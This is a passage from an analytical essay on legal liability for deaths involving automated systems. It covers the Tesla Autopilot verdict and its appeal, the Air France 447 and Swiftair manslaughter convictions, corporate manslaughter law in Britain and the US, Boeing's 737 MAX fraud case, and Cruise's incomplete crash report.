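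But neither of the other two features has to detect a parked car. General Motors already limited where its system worked, and a week's lockout needed no new sensors. The jury could have accepted everything Tesla said about braking and still found the monitoring defective. It is unclear which theory the jury adopted, and this helps Tesla on appeal, because Tesla argues that it should get a new trial if even one theory put to the jury lacked enough evidence.

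The Chamber also predicts that the verdict will discourage carmakers from adding safety features. It is right that Tesla could have reduced its exposure to liability by leaving Autopilot out, since nobody claimed that every 2019 car needed cameras or road limits. But the complaint is odd, because the claimants argued that Autopilot created its own risk by encouraging drivers to stop paying attention, and a company that adds a risk would ordinarily have to manage it. The Chamber's argument would be stronger if there were good evidence that Autopilot, with its weak monitoring, prevented more crashes than it caused.

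Tesla's remaining complaint about liability is that the trial focused on Elon Musk, and that the jury should not have heard his predictions about self-driving cars, evidence about other accidents, or allegations that Tesla had hidden data from the crash. Bloom had already found that Tesla did not withhold or destroy the data in bad faith. Appeal courts normally give trial judges wide latitude in admitting evidence, so Tesla would have to show that she made a serious error.

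### How much punishment a civil jury can impose

The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of liability. Florida allows them only if the claimant proves intentional misconduct or gross negligence by clear and convincing evidence, a standard between the ordinary civil one and proof beyond reasonable doubt. In cases about defective cars, the state's supreme court has required a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". The jury therefore came close to making a criminal finding about Tesla, though nobody had charged the company with a crime and the criminal standard of proof did not apply.

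Tesla relies heavily on *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, in which a Florida appeal court refused in 2025 to allow a claim for punitive damages. The court reasoned that Autopilot was state of the art, met industry standards and came with repeated warnings. Federal judges applying Florida law must follow such a decision unless they have good reason to think the state's supreme court would disagree. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal charity, told the Eleventh Circuit that Florida courts had "all but eliminated" punitive damages in car-defect cases.

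By the end of the trial, Bloom had ruled that neither Tesla's marketing nor its handling of the crash data could justify punitive damages. The remaining grounds were how Tesla had developed Autopilot and responded to earlier accidents, which Tesla says is the same theory that failed in *Banner*. The claimants' best answer is probably that the repeated strikeouts show Tesla recorded a specific driver's misuse and let him continue. That argument would resemble the one about the dog owner in *Knoller*, who had plenty of warnings.

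Even if the punitive award survives, it may be reduced. Florida law normally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation awarded to the claimant. Tesla wants the cap based on its own share of the compensation, $42.57 million, which would limit punitive damages to $127.71 million. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Judge Bloom used the full $129 million, which would raise the cap to $387 million and allow the jury's $200 million award. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution, which forbids grossly excessive punishment, limits the punitive damages here to the amount of compensation it owes.

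| Outcome on appeal | Punitive damages | Tesla's total bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The jury's award stands | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Limit of three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Limit of one times Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | None | $42.57 million |

Tesla's reading of the statute would save it $72.29 million. The Chamber defends that reading with an extreme example, in which a defendant 1 percent responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but, under Bloom's approach, could face $3 million in punitive damages, 300 times as much. Florida's supreme court also used compensation reduced to the defendant's share of fault in 2023, when it judged whether a $16 million award against a tobacco company was out of proportion. Tesla concedes that the court did not expressly decide what the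 statutory limit means.

Tesla probably has the better argument, because the statute bases its limit on punitive damages on what the claimant is awarded, and the court ordered Tesla to pay $42.57 million, not $129 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also side with Tesla, the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reported. Bloom's approach still has some merit, since McGee's worse conduct did not make Tesla's less dangerous, and a defendant only 1 percent to blame would rarely have been grossly negligent.

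Tesla also wants the compensation itself cut, because the jury valued Angulo's loss at $70 million when his own lawyers had asked for $54 million. If the total fell to the $69 million Tesla proposes, its share would be about $23 million, and any limit based on that share would also fall.

### Why Tesla won earlier trials

Tesla won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023. In one, Justine Hsu's Model S had swerved into a kerb on a city street with Autopilot on, and the airbag broke her jaw. A Los Angeles jury awarded her nothing that April. Jurors told Reuters that a distracted driver was to blame and that Tesla had clearly warned that the car did not drive itself.

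In the second case, Micah Lee died when his Model 3 left a highway and hit a tree. His passengers, Lindsay Molander and her eight-year-old son, survived with serious injuries and sued Tesla. Tesla argued that Lee had been drinking and that there was no evidence he had switched Autopilot on, according to Fortune (2023). The jury sided with Tesla on its fourth day of deliberations.

The result in Miami may have been different because the victims there were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that a driver with McGee's 67 percent share of the fault would collect nothing in most states. Whether the victim was driving therefore greatly affects the value of a claim, but it can't explain the Molander verdict, because a child in the passenger seat is as blameless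 as a bystander, and in California even a careless driver can recover part of the loss.

The evidence about the software differed more. In Miami, the parties agreed that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree as the car approached the intersection. In the Molander case, Tesla disputed that Autopilot was on at all, and if it was off, its flaws were irrelevant. The legal theories differed too, because the Molander jury considered a manufacturing defect claim and found no defect, while Bloom threw out the same kind of claim in Miami before it reached the jury. The Miami jury instead heard that Tesla could have changed the design, and the plaintiffs used a log of one driver's misuse to show why it should have. Hsu had no comparable record.

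These are only three verdicts, and they are not a fair sample, because Tesla can settle the cases it is most likely to lose. In April 2024, just before trial, it settled with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose Model X steered into a highway barrier in 2018. The NTSB had concluded that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone, so Tesla could have blamed a careless driver in that case too, but it chose to pay an undisclosed amount. In September 2025, weeks after the Miami verdict, it settled with the family of Jovani Maldonado, a 15-year-old who died when a Tesla on Autopilot hit his father's pickup truck. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported another settlement a year later.

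### The air crash near Cali

Juries were dividing blame between people and automated systems long before Tesla's Autopilot. On 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, hit a mountain while approaching Cali, Colombia. The crash killed 159 of the 163 people on board.

The pilots had accepted a late change to their approach and wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart identified by the letter R. When they entered R, the flight computer selected a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá and more than 100 miles away. The computer's database listed Rozo under its full name. The autopilot turned the plane towards Romeo, and the pilots did not notice at first. When they did, they turned back towards Cali while still descending, and by then there were mountains in the way. Colombian investigators blamed the crew for continuing the approach after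 losing track of where they were.

American settled with most of the families and then tried to recover part of the money from Jeppesen, which had provided the navigation database, and Honeywell, which had made the flight computer. In June 2000 a federal jury in Miami put 75 percent of the fault on American, 17 percent on Jeppesen and 8 percent on Honeywell.

The pilots' mistake did not clear the suppliers of liability, just as McGee's did not clear Tesla. Both juries put most of the blame on the people at the controls, and between a quarter and a third on the companies behind the technology. Two verdicts are too few to suggest a typical split, especially since the Miami jury in 2025 could not assign a share to an employer.

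Whether the person at fault had an employer made a large practical difference to the victims. American was vicariously liable for its pilots' mistakes, so a solvent company had to pay for them. McGee was driving his own car as a private individual, and nobody else was liable for his 67 percent. If an employee carelessly approves an AI agent's proposal at work, the victim is likely to be in the same position as the Cali families, because the employer would normally have to pay the employee's share.

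## Prosecuting companies for deaths

American Airlines had to pay for its pilots' mistakes at Cali because it employed them. But a court usually has to find a fault in a company's own conduct, such as poor training or ignored warnings, to convict it of a killing. Arizona prosecutors saw no basis for charging Uber. French courts are much more willing to convict, and in 2026 they found three aviation companies guilty of manslaughter. Two of those convictions were for the crash of Air France Flight 447, which Elish used as an example of blame falling on the people at the controls.

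### How Flight 447 crashed

The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. The BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, reconstructed what happened in its *Final Report* (2012). Like the NTSB, the BEA does not assign blame.

About four hours into the flight, the captain went to rest and left two copilots in charge. Eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes outside the plane that measure its airspeed. The speed readings then disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the copilots had to fly by hand. The flight computers also switched to a backup mode that no longer kept the plane from stalling. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose most of their lift.

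The left-hand speed display was wrong for 29 seconds and the right-hand one for about a minute at most. The crew could have held the nose and engine power steady until the readings returned. Instead the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and within a minute of the autopilot disconnecting, the plane was outside the limits of safe flight. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The captain returned to the cockpit, but none of the three pilots worked out that the plane was stalling. It hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after the speed readings failed, killing everyone on board.

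The automation made the problem harder for the pilots to understand. The cockpit displayed no message that the computers had found conflicting speeds. The stall warning was designed to cut out when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so it could go silent while the plane was still deep in a stall. The flight director, a pair of crossbars that guide the pilot's steering, kept disappearing. Each time it came back, it prompted the copilot to pull up, according to AIN's *Court Acquits Airbus, Air France in AF447 Manslaughter Trial* (2023).

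The copilots had also never practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. Unlike Vasquez and McGee, they were paying attention to the machine, but they failed because they did not understand what it was doing.

### What the companies knew

Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines told Airbus about 16 incidents in which water or ice had probably blocked at least two probes on an A330 or its sister model, the A340. Nine of the incidents happened in 2008 and three in early 2009. The stall warning sounded briefly in six of them.

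Airbus concluded each time that the systems had worked as designed. It rated the failure "major", the second of four levels of severity, assuming that trained crews would follow the procedure. Because of that rating, Airbus did not have to report the incidents to EASA, the European aviation regulator. From November 2005 EASA heard of no new cases on these planes until September 2008, when French officials forwarded a letter from the director of Air Caraïbes, a small airline that had suffered two of them.

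EASA then reviewed the incidents with Airbus, accepted the rating and decided in March 2009 not to make airlines replace the probes. Air France decided in April to replace them anyway, and modified its first plane on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash.

### The acquittal in 2023

Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but families and pilots' unions appealed, and in 2021 an appeal court ordered both companies to stand trial. After nine weeks of evidence in late 2022, the prosecutors asked for an acquittal.

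On 17 April 2023 the trial court found both companies negligent. Airbus should have had the older probes replaced and should have spotted a pattern in the airlines' reports, and its cockpit display gave pilots less detail about the fault than the plane sent to engineers on the ground. Air France should have reminded its pilots of the earlier incidents. But Judge Sylvie Daunis held that "a probable causal link isn't sufficient" for a crime, as Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023) reported.

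The BEA's findings explain her doubt. The copilots noticed and said aloud that the speed readings were gone, but neither called for the right procedure. A clearer display or a fresh reminder might have helped, but it is hard to be certain that two startled pilots who ignored a stall warning would have acted on either.

Daunis ruled that the companies were still responsible in civil law and scheduled a hearing on outstanding claims. French civil courts can award damages for the loss of a chance to avoid harm, so a claimant need not prove that the harm would certainly have been avoided. A lawyer for the families, Alain Jakubowicz, complained that the court had called the companies "responsible, but not guilty".

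### The conviction in 2026

In France, relatives can appeal against an acquittal only over damages. The prosecutors had asked for the acquittal, but they appealed ten days after the verdict to let the full appeals procedure run its course (quoted in Arab News, *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter over 2009*, 2026). At the second trial, in autumn 2025, prosecutors asked for convictions.

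On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal found Airbus and Air France "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each of them the maximum of €225,000 (Cour d'appel de Paris (2026)).

The Cour d'appel de Paris's *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists four faults by Airbus. Before the accident, Airbus had not provided a message explaining the failure to the crew or introduced a specific procedure for recovering from a stall. It had also underestimated the danger of the blocked probes and been slow to tell airlines what it knew. The list omits the failure to replace the probes, which the trial court had counted against Airbus. Air France was at fault for inadequate training and for poor use of its own crews' reports of icing incidents in 2008 and 2009.

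The appeal court held that each fault had contributed in an "indirect but certain" way to creating the situation that allowed the deaths to happen. This is an easier test than the one the trial court seems to have applied. A judge can be certain that poor training helped put two unprepared copilots in that cockpit without being certain that better training would have saved them. The appeal court went further in places, holding that a stall recovery procedure would have enabled the crew to react properly and noting expert evidence that the plane was still recoverable at 35,000 feet.

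The court rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' mistakes had broken the chain of causation. According to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the trial court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". The phrase "solely and entirely responsible" can't mean that the pilots did everything right, because the court found that the companies had kept them from reacting as they should. The court treated their errors as a result of the companies' negligence, so the errors gave the companies no defence.

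That reasoning is strongest on training. The BEA had named the lack of high-altitude training as a factor in the accident, and nobody can expect a pilot to perform a procedure under extreme stress if he has never practised it in those conditions. The court's finding that Airbus's low severity rating had kept EASA from ordering corrective action is weaker, because EASA reviewed the incidents before the crash and agreed with the rating. The finding may still hold, because EASA depended on Airbus for most of its information, much as the police in Tempe depended on Uber.

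Both companies have appealed to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, so the convictions are not final. The court will not reconsider the facts, according to Airways, but it can uphold the judgment, annul it or order another trial. Airbus's *AF447 Flight* (2026) justifies the appeal on the grounds that the decision contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' submissions at the first trial. Air France similarly said that its criminal liability had been "ruled out twice", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). This is a weak legal argument, because appeal courts are allowed to reach different conclusions from lower ones. The companies' stronger argument is probably that an "indirect but certain" contribution to a dangerous situation falls short of a certain cause of death.

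A lower Paris court used similar reasoning four months later. On 28 September 2026 it convicted the Spanish airline Swiftair over the 2014 crash of an Air Algérie flight in Mali, which killed 116 people. The crew had left an anti-icing system off and the plane stalled. The captain had not completed an adequate proficiency check, and the crew had missed refresher flights they needed after a break from flying (Dominican Republic Post, *Paris court finds Swiftair guilty over 2014 Mali crash that killed 116*, 2026). The judges found that Swiftair's negligence in training had contributed "with certainty" to the accident (allAfrica, *Afrique*, 2026, in French) and imposed the same maximum fine. A Spanish court had earlier dismissed the case against the airline.

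### Pilots who were convicted

The three pilots of Flight 447 died in the crash, so nobody could prosecute them. Pilots who survive have fared worse.

On 26 June 1988 Captain Michel Asseline flew a new Airbus A320 with 130 passengers low over the airfield at Habsheim, in eastern France, during an air show. The plane hit trees beyond the runway and three people died. Asseline blamed the aircraft, then one of the most automated airliners in service, and claimed the engines had responded too slowly. A court convicted him of involuntary manslaughter in 1997, along with his copilot, two Air France officials and the president of the flying club that organised the show. An appeal court later gave him ten months in prison and ten more on probation.

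Neither Airbus nor Air France could have been convicted over the Habsheim crash, because France did not make companies criminally liable until 1994 and the new law did not apply to earlier conduct.

The Brazilian case is closer to Vasquez's. On 29 September 2006 a business jet flown by two Americans, Joseph Lepore and Jan Paladino, collided over the Amazon with a Gol airlines Boeing 737. The jet landed safely, but all 154 people on the 737 died. The jet's transponder, which reports a plane's position and lets collision-avoidance systems detect it, had stopped transmitting well before the collision, and the pilots had not noticed. Air traffic controllers had also left the two planes at the same altitude, flying towards each other. In 2011 a Brazilian judge convicted both pilots of negligence and sentenced them to four years and four months, which he allowed them to serve as community service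 in the United States. An appeal court later shortened the sentence.

The Americans, like Vasquez, were supposed to notice when a safety system was not working. Their failure was also easier to prove than the controllers' or the aviation authority's, though in this case Brazilian courts convicted controllers too.

### Why the country matters so much

French law makes it relatively easy to convict a company of involuntary manslaughter, because ordinary negligence is enough, even if it only indirectly caused the death. Individuals have had more protection since 2000. A person who only indirectly caused a death is guilty only if they deliberately broke a specific safety rule or committed a serious fault that exposed others to a grave danger they could not have been unaware of. A company can therefore be convicted over a weak training programme even if the executive who approved it is not. No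 executives were charged over Flight 447, which disappointed some of the Brazilian families, Airways reports.

Victims' families also have more power in France. They can join a criminal case as civil parties, question the evidence and challenge an investigating judge's decision to close the case. Without that power, the Flight 447 case would have ended in 2019. In Arizona, Herzberg's relatives had no comparable way to force prosecutors to charge Uber.

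Britain created a special offence to replace a rule for convicting companies that had failed. In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Prosecutors charged its operator, P&O European Ferries, but in 1990 the judge stopped the trial because the prosecution could not prove the personal guilt of anyone who counted as the company's "directing mind and will".

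Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, prosecutors can instead rely on failures in how an organisation managed its activities. They must prove that:

- the organisation owed the dead person a duty of care;
- the way it managed or organised its activities caused the death and was a gross breach of that duty, falling far below what could reasonably be expected;
- the way its senior management ran those activities was a substantial element in the breach.

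Senior managers are the people who play a significant role in decisions about the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. Jurors can add together the failures of several managers, even if none is guilty alone, and can consider whether the organisation's culture encouraged or tolerated the failure. The 2026 change to corporate liability probably makes little difference here, because the 2007 Act had already abolished the offence of gross negligence manslaughter for companies.

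Prosecutors would have struggled to prove a gross breach in a case like Flight 447. Airbus could have told a British jury that the regulator had reviewed the same incidents and agreed with the company, making it hard to argue that Airbus's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected. Air France would have been more exposed over training, but it could have answered that airlines generally did not teach these skills at high altitude. The BEA thought pilot training in general gave little assurance that crews would recognise a stall.

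American prosecutors usually have to prove recklessness or criminal negligence, and in many states they must also link the crime to senior management. The best-known trial followed a crash in Indiana in August 1978, when a van hit a Ford Pinto from behind and the Pinto caught fire, killing three teenage girls. Prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide, arguing that it knew the fuel tank was dangerous and had failed to warn owners or fix it. Ford replied that the Pinto had been almost stationary and that the van had hit it hard enough to rupture the tank of any comparable car. The jury acquitted Ford in 1980.

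Ford had faced a maximum fine of only $30,000 in the Indiana trial. In 1978 a California civil jury had awarded $125 million in punitive damages to Richard Grimshaw, who was badly burned in another Pinto, and the judge cut the award to $3.5 million. Even the reduced award was more than a hundred times the maximum fine. American prosecutors can reasonably question whether a difficult homicide trial would add much to civil damages.

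Few companies have been convicted over deaths on a large scale, and Pacific Gas and Electric is the main exception. In 2020 the California utility pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the 2018 Camp Fire, which started when a worn hook on one of its old power lines broke. The evidence was unusually simple because the company owned the line and was responsible for inspecting it, and no operator had made a last-minute mistake for it to blame. Florida prosecutors charged the maintenance firm SabreTech with murder and manslaughter over the 1996 ValuJet plane crash, which killed 110 people, but dropped those charges in 2001.

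### Whether prosecutions make people less honest

Many aviation professionals think that accidents should not lead to criminal prosecution except in extreme cases. In 2006 the Flight Safety Foundation, a US non-profit, and several other aviation bodies signed a resolution opposing such prosecutions, with exceptions for sabotage and for wilful or especially reckless misconduct. They believe safety depends on pilots, controllers and engineers reporting their own mistakes, and worry that people may stop doing so if a prosecutor could use the reports against them.

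There is some evidence that fear of prosecution discourages people from reporting incidents. Dutch air traffic controllers filed about half as many incident reports after prosecutors charged three of their colleagues over a near-collision at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1998. In Denmark, a 2001 law protected people who reported incidents from punishment, and controllers' reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. But the Danish law also made reporting compulsory, so the protection alone can't explain the increase. Both examples also concern individuals who feared for their own jobs and liberty. A company has less to fear from a small fine, and it usually has legal duties to report.

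The objection fits the Flight 447 case badly in one respect. The court convicted Airbus for being slow to share what it knew about the probes, and Air France for not using its pilots' reports properly. It did not punish anyone for being candid. The main French pilots' union, SNPL, whose members write many of those reports, was a civil party in the case. In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the union welcomed the verdict and said it should strengthen a safety culture based on transparency.

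A company's lawyers might still conclude that it is safer to keep fewer records. The 16 incident reports were among the best evidence that Airbus had been warned, so a manufacturer with fewer reports on file would have been harder to convict. Careful logs of how a firm's automated systems fail will likewise be evidence that the firm was warned. A court can reduce that temptation by treating the failure to collect or analyse reports as a fault in itself, which is close to what the Paris judges did with Air France.

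A trial gave the families a way to challenge the claim that the pilots were to blame. Danièle Lamy, who lost her son and leads the victims' association, said that the verdict had "rehabilitated" the pilots, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Suzanne Aillot, of an association for the Air Algérie victims, said that Swiftair had tried to shift the blame to the pilots, the autopilot and Boeing. Safety is a weaker argument for a trial, because the BEA had published the earlier incidents, the training gaps and its 41 recommendations in 2012, ten years before the first trial began. Airlines had already changed how they trained pilots by the time any court ruled on Flight 447.

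### What a small fine achieves

The French maximum comes from a formula. An individual can be fined up to €45,000 for involuntary manslaughter, and a company can be fined five times as much:

5 × €45,000 = €225,000

The limit on the fine does not rise with the number of deaths or the size of the company. According to Insurance Journal, the fine equals a few minutes of either company's revenue. Air France paid families €17,500 per victim in 2009, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). That is nearly 18 times its fine per person killed.

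| Company and year of conviction | Deaths | Fine | Fine per death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airbus, 2026 (under appeal) | 228 | €225,000 | €987 |
| Air France, 2026 (under appeal) | 228 | €225,000 | €987 |
| Swiftair, 2026 | 116 | €225,000 | €1,940 |
| Pacific Gas and Electric, 2020 | 84 | About $3.5 million | About $42,000 |
| Cotswold Geotechnical, 2011 | 1 | £385,000 | £385,000 |

Cotswold Geotechnical, a small engineering firm, was the first company convicted under the British Act, after a trench collapsed and killed a young geologist. Its fine was larger than those imposed on Airbus and Air France, both in total and per death. British courts can impose unlimited fines for the offence, and their sentencing guideline ranges from £180,000 to £20 million, depending partly on turnover.

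A €225,000 fine can't deter a company that sells aircraft for many times that amount. The conviction may have more effect. Airbus and Air France spent years and presumably far more than €225,000 fighting it, and they are still appealing, which suggests that they care about being found guilty. A safety manager can cite the risk of conviction to executives who want to postpone an expensive fix, but this argument is weak if the verdict arrives 17 years later, when most of the people who made the decisions have moved on.

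Raising the maximum fine to a percentage of turnover would be the simplest remedy, but it would give companies even more reason not to report honestly, because their own records could expose them to much larger fines. A court could instead address the fault directly by ordering a company to change its training or accept an outside monitor. American prosecutors have used monitors and reform agreements with Boeing, but they obtained them by charging the company with fraud rather than with causing deaths.

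## Prosecuting companies for misleading regulators and the public

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. American prosecutors charged Boeing with deceiving an aviation regulator, but never with causing the deaths. A homicide case would have been difficult. Both planes belonged to foreign airlines and crashed abroad, so American homicide law would probably not have applied. Boeing could also have blamed the pilots, as Airbus did over Flight 447. The U.S. Department of Justice called the fraud charge the "most serious readily provable offense" when it proposed a plea deal in 2024.

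### What prosecutors have to prove

The details vary between offences, but prosecutors generally have to show that:

- someone made a false statement to an official, or left out something that made the statement misleading;
- the falsehood was material, meaning that it could have influenced the official's decision;
- that person intended to deceive;
- that person was acting for the company.

None of these charges depends on what caused a death, and a company can be guilty even if nobody is hurt. The evidence is also usually better than in a homicide case, where jurors may have to guess what a startled pilot would have done with better training. A report to a regulator has a date, an author and exact wording, and prosecutors can compare it with what the company's staff were telling each other that week. To prove materiality, they can ask the regulator what it would have done if it had known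 the truth.

Prosecutors have the greatest advantage on the last element, because the broad federal rule on corporate crime does not require them to show that a senior manager knew about the deception.

### How Boeing misled the FAA

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and they made its nose pitch up in sharp, high-speed turns, which airliners don't normally make with passengers on board. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down automatically. Boeing later extended the software to nearly the plane's whole speed range, including take-off and landing, according to the facts it admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021).

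Two groups at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had to approve the plane. Boeing disclosed the change to the group that decided whether the plane was airworthy, but not to the group that decided how much training pilots needed. Boeing wanted "Level B" training, which a pilot could finish on a tablet in a few hours. Level D training would have required sessions in a full-flight simulator, which Boeing estimated would cost $243.6 million.

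On 15 November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, Mark Forkner, noticed in a simulator that MCAS was operating at low speed. He wrote to a colleague: "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie because nobody had told them, and the FAA's original briefing had indeed come before the change. The crime Boeing admitted was based on what the two men did after this exchange. A week later Forkner proposed deleting the reference to MCAS from the FAA's draft training report, saying that MCAS worked only outside normal flight, and he repeated the request in January 2017. The FAA published the report that July with Level B training and no mention of MCAS, so the airlines' manuals left it out too.

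Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The MCAS software had activated on both flights, and the Lion Air pilots were supervising it without any mention of it in their manuals.

On 7 January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to defer the prosecution for three years. They would drop the charge if Boeing paid $2.51 billion, reported to them and maintained a programme to prevent fraud. Of that sum, $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, and Boeing could count money it had already paid them. Prosecutors set the fine itself at $243.6 million, the amount Boeing had saved on simulator training, and did not factor in the 346 deaths.

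They also concluded that senior management had not facilitated the deception. In many states that conclusion would have ruled out a homicide conviction, but it did not affect the federal charge.

### The acquittal of Mark Forkner

Prosecutors then charged Forkner himself. A federal jury acquitted him on 23 March 2022, according to an update to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA* reported that the jurors took less than two hours to clear him of four counts of wire fraud. He was the only Boeing employee charged, and one juror blamed a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", according to FLYING.

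The documents that made the case against Boeing look simple were more ambiguous at Forkner's trial. The chat suggested that he knew the FAA had the wrong information, but also that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him. Other Boeing staff had told a different part of the FAA about the change, which made a plot to hide it less plausible. Boeing's admissions did not bind Forkner. He was charged with wire fraud, which requires a scheme to obtain money or property, while the charge against Boeing required only that it had dishonestly obstructed a government function. His lawyers presented him as a scapegoat, and the jury may have been reluctant to convict one pilot for a company's failure.

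### Whether the deception caused the deaths

The families had no say in the 2021 agreement. In February 2020 the department had told one of their representatives that it was not investigating Boeing, a mistake it later blamed on "a regrettable and inadvertent internal miscommunication", according to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). US law gives crime victims the right to confer with prosecutors, but the department argued that people who died in a plane crash were not victims of a fraud on the FAA.

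Judge Reed O'Connor disagreed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Second Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2022). He found that if Boeing had told the truth, the FAA would have required simulator training and put MCAS in its report. Foreign regulators, who generally follow the FAA, would have done the same. The pilots would then have known to flip the switches that override MCAS, and could have landed safely. An earlier crew of the same Lion Air plane had done this with help from a third pilot in the cockpit.

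Prosecutors argued that the crashes had other causes, such as a wrongly installed sensor on the Lion Air plane. O'Connor answered that an event can have several causes. His reasoning is less convincing for the second crash, because by then the FAA had issued an emergency directive that included instructions for deactivating MCAS. He replied that Boeing was still misleading the FAA, so pilots lacked full information. That was enough on the balance of probabilities, the standard he applied, but a criminal jury might well have had a reasonable doubt.

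The ruling gave the families a right to be heard, but in 2023 O'Connor held that the department had violated their right to confer and that he still could not change the agreement.

### The rejected plea and the dismissal

In January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. That May, prosecutors declared that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, as Fortune (2024) reported, but O'Connor rejected the deal in December. One reason was that Boeing could have vetoed the prosecutors' choice of independent monitor. Another was that a diversity policy would have applied to that choice, according to Fortune (2025).

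On 29 May 2025, with a trial approaching, prosecutors signed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge.

| | 2021 agreement | 2025 agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million |
| Payments to victims' families | $500 million | A further $444.5 million |
| Compensation for airlines | $1.77 billion | None |
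| Spending on compliance, quality and safety | No set sum | At least $455 million |
| Oversight | Boeing reports to prosecutors | Boeing and a consultant it hires report to prosecutors |
| Total | $2.51 billion | $1.14 billion |

The second total also makes the deal look better than it was, because Boeing could count its spending on safety since July 2024. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025) thought a non-prosecution agreement was "as good as it gets" for a company unless prosecutors drop the case outright.

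O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025 while criticising the deal at length. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he called the department's fear of losing at trial "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive had signed a confession. He also thought it made little sense to let a company that had failed to reform choose its own consultant. But under the case law, a judge cannot refuse a dismissal merely because he disagrees with prosecutors about the public interest.

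The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, rejected the families' challenge on 31 March 2026. It held that it had no power to review the dismissal, and that the dispute over the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had released the Justice Department from it. *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reports that the court refused in May to rehear the case. In *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the families' lawyer complained that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now said it came too late. The complaint is fair because Boeing's own breach ended up preventing review of the 2021 agreement.

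Other families wanted the case to end. Boeing's lawyer told the appeal court that more than 60 of them "affirmatively supported" the agreement, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

### The civil trials

Boeing settled the vast majority of the families' lawsuits on undisclosed terms. It accepted responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in the civil litigation, so juries in those cases decided only how much it owed. Chicago juries awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old American, in May 2026, and $29 million to the family of Michael Ryan, a UN engineer, that August, according to BSS's *US jury awards $29 mn damages to Boeing 737 MAX victim's family* (2026). The 2025 agreement provides about $1.3 million for each person killed, and families who accept the money can still sue.

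Ryan's widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, had also led the challenge in the Fifth Circuit. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that at her trial she heard Boeing admit full responsibility in a public courtroom for the first time. She had not heard this in the criminal case because Boeing made its admissions in writing and then pleaded not guilty at its only arraignment.

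### Cruise's incomplete crash report

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped, but failed to detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

Cruise staff briefed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, by video call the next morning. They did not mention the dragging, and technical problems stopped that part of their video from playing. The written report Cruise filed that afternoon had to describe what happened after the crash, but it also omitted the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day but never corrected the report, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*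 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

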